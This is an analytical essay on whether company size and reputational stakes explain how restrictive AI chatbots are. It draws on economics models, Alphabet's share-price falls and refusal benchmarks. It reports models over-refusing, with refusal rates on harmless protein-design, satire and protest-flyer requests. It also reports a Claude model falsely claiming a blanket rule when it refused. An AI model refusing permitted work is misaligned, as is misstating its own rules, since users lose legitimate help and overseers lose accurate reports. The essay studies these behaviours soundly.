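# Firm Size, Reputational Risk and Differences in What AI Models Will Do

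## How companies decide what their models refuse

AI companies differ widely in what they let people do with their models. One chatbot will write a crude joke about a head of state and another will decline. A common explanation is that large, established companies have more reputation to lose from a scandal, so their models refuse more than those of startups, and more than models that anyone can download. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told employees that the company had much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2022) reprinted.

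A refusal is a response that declines the user's request, or a block by a surrounding filter that has the same effect. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless or legitimate request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a fault if the model replies with a list of ethical questions instead.

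### Five places where a request can fail

Developers start from a usage policy, their written rules on what people may use the models for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bans weapons development, harassment, defamation, malicious hacking, real-money gambling and political campaigning, among much else. Developers need safeguards to enforce these rules, namely model training, filters, monitoring and account controls.

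The rules also tend to be vague. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, read the policies of six chatbots for a free-speech think tank. None of the six companies defined precisely which groups its hate-speech rule protected, so the real decision about what to refuse is made later, when the rule is applied. They also judged the hate-speech rules to be even more restrictive than those of social media platforms, although a chatbot's answer, unlike a public post, goes to one person.

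Developers shape much of what a model refuses during training. After the model has learned language from text, its developer scores its answers and adjusts it towards the ones that score well, so that it comes to decline some requests without any outside check. OpenAI describes the behavior it trains for in a public document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest. Nobody can override them, and they mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the businesses and programmers who build on the model, then the user's own. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can lift them implicitly. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing.

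The same document openly gives reputation as a reason for OpenAI's rules. One of the three goals it lists is to keep the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that legal and communications staff give input on the text alongside researchers. It is hard to tell how much reputation influenced any particular rule, because preventing harm and avoiding blame for it usually call for the same rule.

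A model's learned behavior can also differ from its developer's written rules, so a refusal may be an accident rather than a company decision. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published specifications of how they should behave. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79%, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, and OpenAI has since reported broad improvement. But it says models can still depart from its rules because training lags behind new rules, sometimes teaches the wrong lesson, and never covers every case.

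The other layers sit outside the model. A system prompt is text that a service's operator places before the conversation to instruct the model, usually hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and can block either one. A company that monitors its service can also restrict or close an account. OpenAI reserves the right to do this and lets people appeal.

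Who controls these layers depends on how the user reaches the model. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the developer controls all of them. When other businesses build the model into their own products through an API (a programming interface), the developer shares control with them. The developer has very little control over an open-weight model, because others can download, run and alter its trained parameters.

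| Layer | Developer's own chatbot | API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Developer | Developer, plus the customer's own terms | Developer, through a license that it can rarely enforce |
| Training | Developer | Developer | Developer until release, then anyone with the skill to retrain it |
| System prompt | Developer | Mostly the customer, beneath the developer's fixed rules | Whoever runs the model |
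| Filters | Developer | Developer and customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Account bans | Developer | Developer over customers, customers over their users | Nobody, unless a hosting company runs the model |

A model can be available in more than one way. *That Violates My Policies* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025), which compared eight developers, counted the models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta as open-weight, but people could also use all three through a website. A request blocked on the website may not be blocked when someone else hosts the model. Meta published filters, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, to go with its Llama models, but whoever runs Llama decides whether to switch them on.

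### A protest flyer passes through the layers

Suppose a user wants a satirical flyer for a protest against a plan to close a city's libraries. It should show the mayor as a king feeding books to a dragon, above an invented royal decree.

OpenAI's written rules appear to allow the flyer about libraries. The company bans political campaigning, but OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and a single flyer about libraries doesn't meet that definition. The answer would change if the mayor were running for re-election and the user asked for forty anti-mayor versions, one for each neighborhood. That would be segmented campaign messaging, which OpenAI prohibits even when a person reviews every copy. Drawing the mayor as a king is fine, but a photorealistic image of the mayor might break the rule against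 using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected other developers' rules in mid-2025, and those rules would have treated the flyer differently. DeepSeek prohibited "offensive" or "vulgar" content, which covers a good deal of satire. Google banned "hateful" activity but could make exceptions on artistic grounds. xAI, the maker of Grok, had no hate-speech policy and warned users that some features might produce coarse language and crude humor.

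None of OpenAI's hard rules seems to forbid the flyer, but the model may still refuse to write it if it has learned to be careful around politics. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight models were more likely to set out the arguments for a position than to write a social media post on it, and a flyer is much closer to a post.

If a pupil makes the same request in a school homework app whose system prompt tells the model to avoid local politics, the model should decline, because the app maker's instructions outrank the pupil's. The app maker chose this refusal, but the pupil may well blame the company behind the model. OpenAI gives app makers wide latitude because it expects those who impose "overly restrictive rules" to lose business to competitors.

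A filter could still block the flyer after the model has written it. If the decree orders the burning of every book and every librarian, a program that screens for violent threats may flag the joke as a real threat. The user sees a refusal in both cases and often cannot tell whether it came from the model or the filter.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent their requests through APIs, using a Google cloud service for the Alibaba and Meta models. Their results therefore describe the trained models plus any filters those services apply, which is not quite what people use in the companies' own chatbots.

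Someone who asks for a single flyer should not lose their account, but someone who asks for the forty campaign versions could, since OpenAI lists account restrictions among the penalties for breaking its campaign rules. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to lose. Only the model's training can make it refuse, and the user can try to get around that by rewording the request, writing a new system prompt or retraining the model.

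### What "restrictive" can mean

The flyer is an example of lawful content that might embarrass the company. Companies refuse dangerous help, by contrast, such as instructions for a weapon or for breaking into a computer network, because somebody might act on the answer. A developer with no reputation to protect might still refuse such requests out of conscience or fear of the law. A company can also restrict people by delaying a model's release or giving it only to chosen users, as Fortune (2023) described Google doing while OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

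A developer that is strict in one area may be permissive in another. Alibaba publishes its model's parameters, which is about as permissive as a release can be, but its Qwen model was the most restrictive of the eight that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested on sensitive political subjects, a result they link to Chinese state control. OpenAI promises its users "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create", but it bans weapons development and grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions to some of its rules. Restrictiveness, meaning how much a developer's rules, training and filters together stop users from doing, therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of content, and a single ranking from strict to lax could not place Alibaba accurately.

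### What "large" can mean

Size is just as ambiguous, since it can mean the company's total value, the number of people who use its AI, or the amount of business outside AI that a scandal could damage. In December 2022, Google was larger than OpenAI by all three measures. Google had a market value of over $1.2 trillion, according to Newsio, and a search engine that a bad chatbot could discredit, while OpenAI was a startup whose chatbot was two weeks old.

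Company value no longer separates them so neatly, and "startup" no longer describes OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. In November 2026 OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), roughly what Google was worth when Dean drew his contrast. Anthropic, the maker of Claude and once a small startup, was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading that month (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). xAI has been part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX went public in June at roughly $1.77 trillion (Betz and Revell, 2026, *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world's first trillionaire*).

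Ranking the companies by users gives a different order. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, a looser measure. Meta looks much smaller if one counts only Muse, the AI agent it launched in August. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that a little over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October. That figure excludes people who use Meta's AI features inside WhatsApp or Instagram.

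Outside AI, though, Meta is a very large company. Veiga put the average daily audience of its apps at 3.64 billion people. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, while Deutscher relayed a figure of $50 billion a year for OpenAI's sales rate at the end of that quarter. Google has search and advertising to protect, Microsoft has Windows, Office and its cloud business, and SpaceX has rockets and satellites. Microsoft has also put money into at least four OpenAI funding rounds, so trouble at OpenAI could affect it through its investments as well as its own products.

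OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Moonshot have almost no business outside AI. DeepSeek, also Chinese, grew out of a hedge fund. Mistral, Moonshot and DeepSeek are worth far less than the American companies, and none of the three has an audience like ChatGPT's.

The reputation explanation's predictions depend on the measure used. If caution depends on a company's total value, OpenAI and Anthropic should by now be about as cautious as Google was in 2022. If it depends on the risk of damage to a company's other businesses, those two should still be less cautious than Google, Microsoft and Meta, and Grok should have become stricter once it shared an owner with a rocket company.

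OpenAI's history fits the first prediction badly, at least on access. According to the change log for its usage policies, OpenAI did not let customers build tweet generators in early 2021, when the company was small. Until November 2022 it required customers to register their applications. It then dropped registration and relied on monitoring for violations instead. It has not restored the general requirement as it has grown, although services that resell direct access to its models now need its approval. This example covers only one company and one kind of restriction, and OpenAI's technology and competition also changed a great deal over those years. Either change could have led it to loosen the rules regardless of its size.

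## Why a company with more to lose might restrict more

A company that refuses a request will lose some of the customers it turns away, but granting the request carries a small risk of a scandal. The reputation explanation works only if large and small companies reach different decisions when they weigh the lost business against that risk.

Call the cost of a scandal L. This is the company's reputational stake, meaning the value it would lose if the public, customers, investors or officials blamed it for something its model produced. Suppose a filter lowers the yearly chance of a scandal by d, and drives away users worth C a year. The company gains from the filter if

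d × L > C

To use invented numbers, suppose a filter cuts the yearly chance of a scandal from 1% to 0.5% and costs $10 million a year in lost users. If a scandal would cost a startup $200 million, the filter saves it an average of $1 million a year, so the startup leaves the filter off. If a scandal would cost an incumbent, a company that already holds a large market position, $20 billion, the filter saves it an average of $100 million a year, so the incumbent turns the filter on, even if its people are no more principled than the startup's. The filter saves more than it costs when a scandal would cost the company more than $2 billion.

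### When size cancels out

The example's weak point is its assumption that both companies lose the same $10 million in users, which makes sense only if their chatbots are about the same size. If the incumbent's chatbot is 100 times larger and the filter annoys the same share of its users, the incumbent loses $1 billion a year to save $100 million. It should then leave the filter off, as the startup does.

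Suppose a scandal costs a fixed fraction l of a company's size S, and a filter costs a fixed fraction c of it. The filter is worth adopting if d × l × S > c × S, where d is how much it reduces the probability of a scandal. S cancels, so both companies make the same choice. Size affects the choice only if the expected loss and the filter's cost grow at different rates. For example, a scandal might damage the company's other businesses, publicity might grow faster than revenue, or bankruptcy might limit what a small company can lose.

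| Invented case | Startup saves / loses per year | Incumbent saves / loses per year | Who adopts the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots of equal size, and the incumbent has other businesses to protect | $1 million / $10 million | $100 million / $10 million | Incumbent only |
| Incumbent's chatbot is 100 times larger | $1 million / $10 million | $100 million / $1 billion | Neither |
| The same, but fame raises the incumbent's risk, and the filter cuts it from 20% to 10% | $1 million / $10 million | $2 billion / $1 billion | Incumbent only |

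The table's top row describes Google in December 2022, when it had hardly any chatbot users to lose. Its executives argued that a chatbot's mistakes could damage the reputation of Google's more trusted products, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. By this reasoning, a company's caution depends on the size of its other businesses relative to its AI business, not on its total size. Google should therefore have become less cautious as Gemini grew. OpenAI had no such businesses to protect, so it had no such reason to become more cautious as it grew.

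SpaceX is a harder case. Its AI unit, which includes xAI and the social network X, brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios's *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). At that pace it would bring in about $3.3 billion a year, less than a fifth of SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion, so SpaceX has plenty of other business to damage. But satellite launch customers probably care about price and reliability, which a rude chatbot doesn't affect. Damage seems more likely to spread through governments. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX had warned it could lose access to some markets over its AI products, and that it was unclear whether this could affect all of SpaceX or only xAI.

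Publicity could also make a company's size matter. A shocking answer from a famous chatbot makes a better news story than the same answer from an obscure one, and a chatbot with more users has more chances to produce it. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) assumes in its economic model that the incumbent must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. This is reasonable, but the size of the effect matters a great deal. In the example, the incumbent's filter has to prevent at least ten times as much risk as before to be worth $1 billion in lost users. The effect also depends on expectations, since a company that advertises a crude chatbot probably gets less attention when the chatbot is crude.

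### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

A company can't pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects people and firms that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful. Shavell also considers an electric company with $100 million in assets that is thinking of building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions.

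In Shavell's model, someone who might cause an accident chooses how much to spend on care. Spending x lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each additional dollar lowers it by less. If an accident does harm h, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x) × h. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm must pay for it, but a person whose assets y are smaller than h pays only y. If he is neutral about risk, he therefore minimizes x + p(x) × y, and the smaller y is, the less care is worth his while. Shavell proved that under this rule people with very few assets take no care at all. Above a certain level of assets, care rises with assets.

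Now suppose that each company could be liable for $20 billion if its model helped somebody cause a disaster, and that the startup has only $200 million. The filter prevents the same $100 million of expected harm a year at either company. The startup's owners save $1 million of that. The other $99 million benefits potential victims, and nobody pays the startup for it.

The gap narrows under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless. A company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even one that could not pay for the whole loss may find that care worthwhile. Lawmakers could also require companies to hold minimum assets or buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such rules can shut out companies that ought to be allowed to operate, and that insurance weakens the incentive to be careful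 when the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. To avoid weakening that incentive for AI companies, insurers would have to judge the quality of a model's safeguards.

Bankruptcy matters for harms larger than a company's assets, such as a cyberattack on a power grid. It doesn't explain why a startup's chatbot might tell a crude joke about a head of state when a large company's won't, because no court would bankrupt a startup over one. Yet people usually have such jokes in mind when they say that big companies are too careful. Even a trillion-dollar company could cause more damage than it could pay for, though it still has more reason to be careful than a startup. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

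### Reputation as a bond

Companies often keep promises even when nobody could sue them for breaking them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when keeping such promises is in a company's interest. In their model, customers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. A firm can promise high quality, deliver something cheaper to make and keep the difference, but only once, because customers tell each other and all stop buying.

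The firm keeps its promise if the future profits it would forfeit are worth more than the gain from cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm has no such profits to lose, so it cheats. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than the product costs to make. The extra profit works like a deposit that the firm loses if it cheats. At an interest rate of 5%, a firm in this model stays honest as long as a year of cheating would earn it less than 21 times what a year of honesty does.

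Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains how a newcomer acquires the bond. The newcomer sells good products at a loss until customers trust it, and the higher price it can charge later makes up for those losses.

The value of the bond depends on a company's expected profits, which its present size may not reflect. A startup that expects to dominate its market has a valuable reputation to protect, while an old company about to abandon a product has little reason to protect that product's name. Klein and Leffler do see one advantage in size: if news spreads imperfectly, a large firm's customers are more likely to know someone else who has bought from it, so the firm can profit from cheating for less time.

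This may not apply to a crude joke, though. In the model, the angry person is a customer who paid for quality and didn't get it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a crude joke and gets one has no complaint. The people who object are usually bystanders, and their anger costs the developer money only if it reaches paying customers, investors or officials. A bank that uses the developer's AI to answer its own customers may well care what the AI says to other people. A person who wants a satirical flyer about a library closure probably doesn't, and would consider a refusal a defect in the product. Concern for its reputation could then lead a developer to refuse less.

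A developer can also suffer from a scandal it had no part in. Klein and Leffler note that if customers can't tell firms apart, one firm's bad product hurts the whole industry. Anthropic apparently worries about this too. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning about a serious safety incident involving any advanced AI, even if its own models were not to blame. Anthropic can't prevent an incident at another company by adding filters to Claude.

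### The case for the careful startup

A startup with a single product may have more to fear from a scandal than a giant does. A $200 million loss would destroy a company worth $200 million, while a $20 billion loss would have cost Google less than 2% of its value in late 2022. Founders also tend to have most of their wealth in their own company, and people who dislike risk will pay extra to avoid such a loss. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse person who could pay for the whole accident would presumably take more care than is best for society.

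A startup's investors usually own pieces of many companies and can afford to lose one. Most startups also have a good chance of failing anyway. If a startup has a 90% chance of failing for other reasons, a scandal that destroys it costs its owners, on average, only a tenth of what success would have been worth. A startup running out of money might therefore take almost any risk that brings in users, though one run by cautious founders could be stricter than Google.

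As of December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints that xAI's chatbot Grok had created sexualized images, according to Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That is nearly two-thirds of the AI unit's revenue for the first quarter of 2026, but only about 0.03% of what SpaceX was worth when it went public. SpaceX could therefore absorb a loss that would have hurt an independent xAI far more.

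A large company can also pay for better filters. A cheap filter might block every message that contains the word "kill", including a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen program. A better one takes context into account. Say the better filter costs $20 million a year to build and run, prevents as many scandals as the cheap one, and drives away only one-twentieth as many users. The incumbent with the larger chatbot would spend that $20 million and lose another $50 million a year from departing users, but save $100 million, so it would adopt this filter even though it was right to reject the cheap one.

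The startup would pay $20.5 million for the better filter but lose only $10 million with the cheap one. If its business customers insisted on a filter, it would choose the cheap one and refuse far more harmless requests than the incumbent. A large company could therefore have stricter rules on dangerous content and still refuse fewer harmless requests. Tests that count only refusals of harmless requests would not detect the stricter rules.

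### What Alphabet's share price can show

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has twice lost a great deal of market value after an AI embarrassment. In February 2023 Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a sample answer that credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile had taken the first one in 2004. Reuters pointed out the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day, which cut the company's market value by about $100 billion.

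A year later Google's Gemini model produced pictures of people of color as Nazi-era German soldiers, and it declined some requests for pictures of white people. On February 22, 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on February 26, reducing its market value by about $90 billion.

Taken at face value, these reputational stakes are very large. If a scandal costs $100 billion, a filter that lowers the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point is worth $500 million a year.

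But neither embarrassment came from a model that was too permissive. Bard got a fact wrong, which a stricter usage policy would not have prevented. Gemini's problems came largely from Google's precautions. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, explained afterwards that the company had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where a range made no sense, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended. If investors were punishing Google for Gemini's pictures, they were reacting to badly applied caution. The simple cost comparison leaves this out because it assumes that a filter can only make scandals less likely.

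A one-day fall in share price shows that investors as a group valued a company's future profits less at the end of the day than at the start. Researchers estimate how much of the fall is specific to the company by subtracting the wider market's movement, a method called an event study. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7% on the day of the Bard fall, which leaves roughly six percentage points specific to Alphabet. The index barely moved on February 26, 2024, when Alphabet also fell. Both falls were much larger than Alphabet's usual daily movements, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

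Why investors sold is less clear. Microsoft had shown a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the day before the share price fell, and Google's presentation in Paris on the day of the fall underwhelmed many people. Investors may have cared little about Bard's mistake about the telescope and a lot about Google losing search to Microsoft. That fear would push Google to release products faster, whereas the reputation explanation requires pressure to be more cautious.

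Alphabet's shares recovered within about two months of the Bard fall and within a month of the Gemini fall. Other news also moved the price during those periods, so the recovery doesn't prove that there was no damage, but it does make a lasting loss of $100 billion seem unlikely.

Share prices are even less useful for comparing large companies with small ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no publicly traded shares in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can look up how much market value they lost after an incident. The two Google episodes are also famous partly because the shares fell, and AI mistakes that investors ignored are easier to forget. A fair test would start with a list of AI incidents compiled without looking at share prices. It would then compare the losses of larger and smaller listed companies as a percentage of their market value, and separate incidents of permissiveness from factual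 errors.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business. These descriptions need careful reading because companies also use them to protect themselves against later lawsuits, and they list outcomes that may never happen, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* points out.

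The length of a company's risk disclosures seems a poor measure of its reputational stakes. Anthropic filed its listing documents in October 2026. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Anthropic's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Quantinuum ranked second on the same chart, with 50,400 words, although it makes quantum computers and has no popular chatbot that could embarrass it.

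Anthropic told investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, government intervention or "reputational harm". This is the usual worry about a model that does too much, but Anthropic also saw a risk in one of its restrictions. It had refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases, Nolan reported.

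A company can't rely on restricting its models more to protect its reputation, because investors, chatbot users and the officials who sign its contracts may want different things. It has to decide whose opinion matters most.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticized the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else. This is a fair criticism of the filing as a guide to AI's dangers, but the focus on investors makes the filing useful evidence of reputational stakes, which are by definition the company's own losses. Harm to other people enters the cost comparison only when someone makes the company bear a loss for it.

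Fear of scandal is only one possible reason for Anthropic's caution and Claude's refusals. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers want only to maximize wealth and don't value honesty for its own sake. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects.

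SpaceX addressed permissiveness more directly in its own filing in May 2026. It told investors that Grok had "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as quoted by PC Gamer. Zeff and Dave reported that SpaceX warned these modes could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. SpaceX was one of the most valuable companies in the world, yet it was still offering the modes when it gave this warning. Perhaps it expected them to attract enough users to justify the risk, or perhaps Musk simply wanted them.

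## What refusal tests show about large firms, startups and open models

If reputation makes large companies stricter, their models should refuse the same requests more often than small companies' models do. Several groups have sent identical requests to many developers' models and counted the refusals. None of these groups set out to study company size, but sorting their results by size shows no overall pattern.

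### Contentious speech

SpeechMap, an open research project that runs on volunteers and donations, asks models to write contentious speech, such as satire, protest material and unpopular moral arguments. A second AI model classifies each answer as complete, evasive or a denial. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that are complete. The project has collected 569,000 answers from 269 models, or about 2,100 per model.

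SpeechMap also ranks developers by a six-month moving average across all their models, with the newest releases counting most. As of May 2026, France's Mistral ranked first, xAI second and Google DeepMind third. Anthropic ranked twentieth with a score of 39.3. TNG, a German consultancy, ranked fourth with 77.2, so Google must have been at least about 38 points ahead of Anthropic.

The judge is a Grok model made by xAI, one of the ranked companies. It replaced an OpenAI model, mainly because it cut the cost of judging each model from $9.91 to 66 cents. When SpeechMap rejudged all the old answers with it, about 5% of the verdicts changed, and the overall share of complete answers hardly moved. Anthropic lost 3.6 points, more than any other developer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%. But Anthropic's models weren't the only ones to drop, and one of Google's open-weight Gemma models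 fell even further, from 82.5% to 74.6%. The choice of judge can change the order of developers with close scores, as it did when Google moved from fourth place to third, but it can't explain a gap of 38 points.

A model's settings can affect its score more than the choice of judge does. Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it answered directly, and the lower score kept xAI out of first place. xAI has the same reputation to protect in both modes. SpeechMap's explanation is that training a model to reason can shift its other behavior unless the developer keeps checking for such shifts.

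xAI also changed an earlier score on purpose. When Grok 4 Fast came out, it scored about 78%, which was low for an xAI model. Someone at xAI then asked for a retest, SpeechMap reported, because the company had rewritten the system prompt to reduce refusals. The scores rose to 94.1% with reasoning and 97.9% without. xAI apparently saw a reputation for refusing as the problem. Its concern for its name led it to loosen a model, the opposite of what the reputation explanation predicts.

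### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six developers on political criticism. The Board is a group of outside experts who review Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through an independent trust, and one of the models was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The Board says Meta had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It picked four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It sent each of the ten models seven requests about every target, five times each, for a total of 14,000. After technical failures, 13,524 answers remained. The Board sent the requests in English from Australia in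 March 2026, through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and switched off the services' extra filters, so its results describe the models more than the products built on them.

Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a permissive country and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% for permissive countries and 30% for restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had nearly equal rates, at 23% and 24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16% and 59%.

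These figures come from the report's text, but one of its tables contradicts them. The table of refusal rates for Taiwan shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests, although the text says repeatedly that this model never refused. Swapping Google's two rows with DeepSeek's two, and the two GPT rows with each other, makes the table agree with the text, so the rows are probably mislabeled. The error doesn't affect the Claude rows, which show Claude Opus 4.1 refusing 47.5% of requests about the other four permissive countries and 82.5% of those about Taiwan. That makes it the strictest of the ten models on permissive countries.

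Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the protest flyer in all five tests targeting Donald Trump and all five targeting King Charles. It refused in all five tests for each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. Some of these refusals included the false claim that it doesn't make such flyers about any political leader, so a model's account of its own rules is poor evidence of its developer's policy. The pattern is also odd for a company that fears scandal, because an American president can probably do more damage to an American AI company than any of the other leaders can. The Oversight Board says it can't tell whether training data, later training or deliberate rules caused the difference.

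The models ranked differently on the other five requests. Three asked for a yes or no opinion, for example on whether a leader had done a good job. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused to give one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had written every flyer and limerick in the earlier requests, was among the most reluctant, along with Claude Opus 4.1. Of the last two requests, one asked for a justification of violence against the authorities and the other for a limerick endorsing it. Most of the ten models refused these more than 90% of the time. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Flash at 72% and Grok 4 Fast at 73%.

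### Biology research and dangerous requests

Shavell's argument about bankruptcy applies to disasters, not crude jokes, so refusal tests on biology requests are better suited than tests on satire to finding an effect of firm size.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests about protein design. The researchers, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wrote the requests in 47 "matched triples", sets of three that describe the same research task and differ only in the target. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the harmless version, the target is an ordinary human protein. In the borderline version it comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and in the riskiest version it is a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. If a model answers the harmless request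 and refuses the riskiest one, the target must be the reason, because the task is the same.

Each model received every request five times. The main measure, strict refusal, counts answers that decline the task or deflect to a different one. On the harmless requests, Kimi K2.6 from China's Moonshot refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third. None of the remaining 13 models refused more than 6%.

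Over all 141 requests, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi. After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, the researchers found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic as for other developers. A model that refuses one request in ten has one refusal for every nine answers, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 21 gives 21 to 9, a refusal rate of 70%.

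The estimate is uncertain because the calculation covers only 18 models, four of them Anthropic's, and a single model's answers tend to resemble each other. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.7 to 77.6, and even the low end is a large effect. Treating each request as a separate piece of evidence gives a narrower interval, from 14.6 to 30.3.

Claude's refusals may come from filters on Anthropic's service rather than from how the company trains the model. Of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals, 99.8% gave safety policy as the main reason. Weidener and colleagues think a small set of standard refusals explains this better than case-by-case reasoning by the model. In a smaller follow-up test, most of the Claude refusals came back as filtered content. The odds ratio therefore measures Anthropic's whole service, including its filters.

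They also wrote 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, because they asked for practical help in making something more harmful and had no research or medical purpose. Each model received every request five times, for 75 attempts per model. All four Claude models, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused once.

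Moonshot, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta all publish these models' weights, so openness can't explain why Kimi refused nearly every request and the other three refused almost none. Weidener and colleagues give no cause for Kimi's refusals. Moonshot may have trained it to avoid the whole subject, or a filter at the hosting service may have blocked some requests, in which case a person who downloads Kimi would see fewer refusals. The other three models treated the clearly harmful requests almost exactly like the harmless ones, so their low refusal rates don't reflect a judgment that the risks were acceptable.

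System prompts can change how often a model refuses. In the follow-up test, the researchers tried four other system prompts on five of the models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon's Nova Pro, mainly when the prompt told the model to refuse if in doubt. A business that builds on one of these three can make it much more cautious than it was in the main test.

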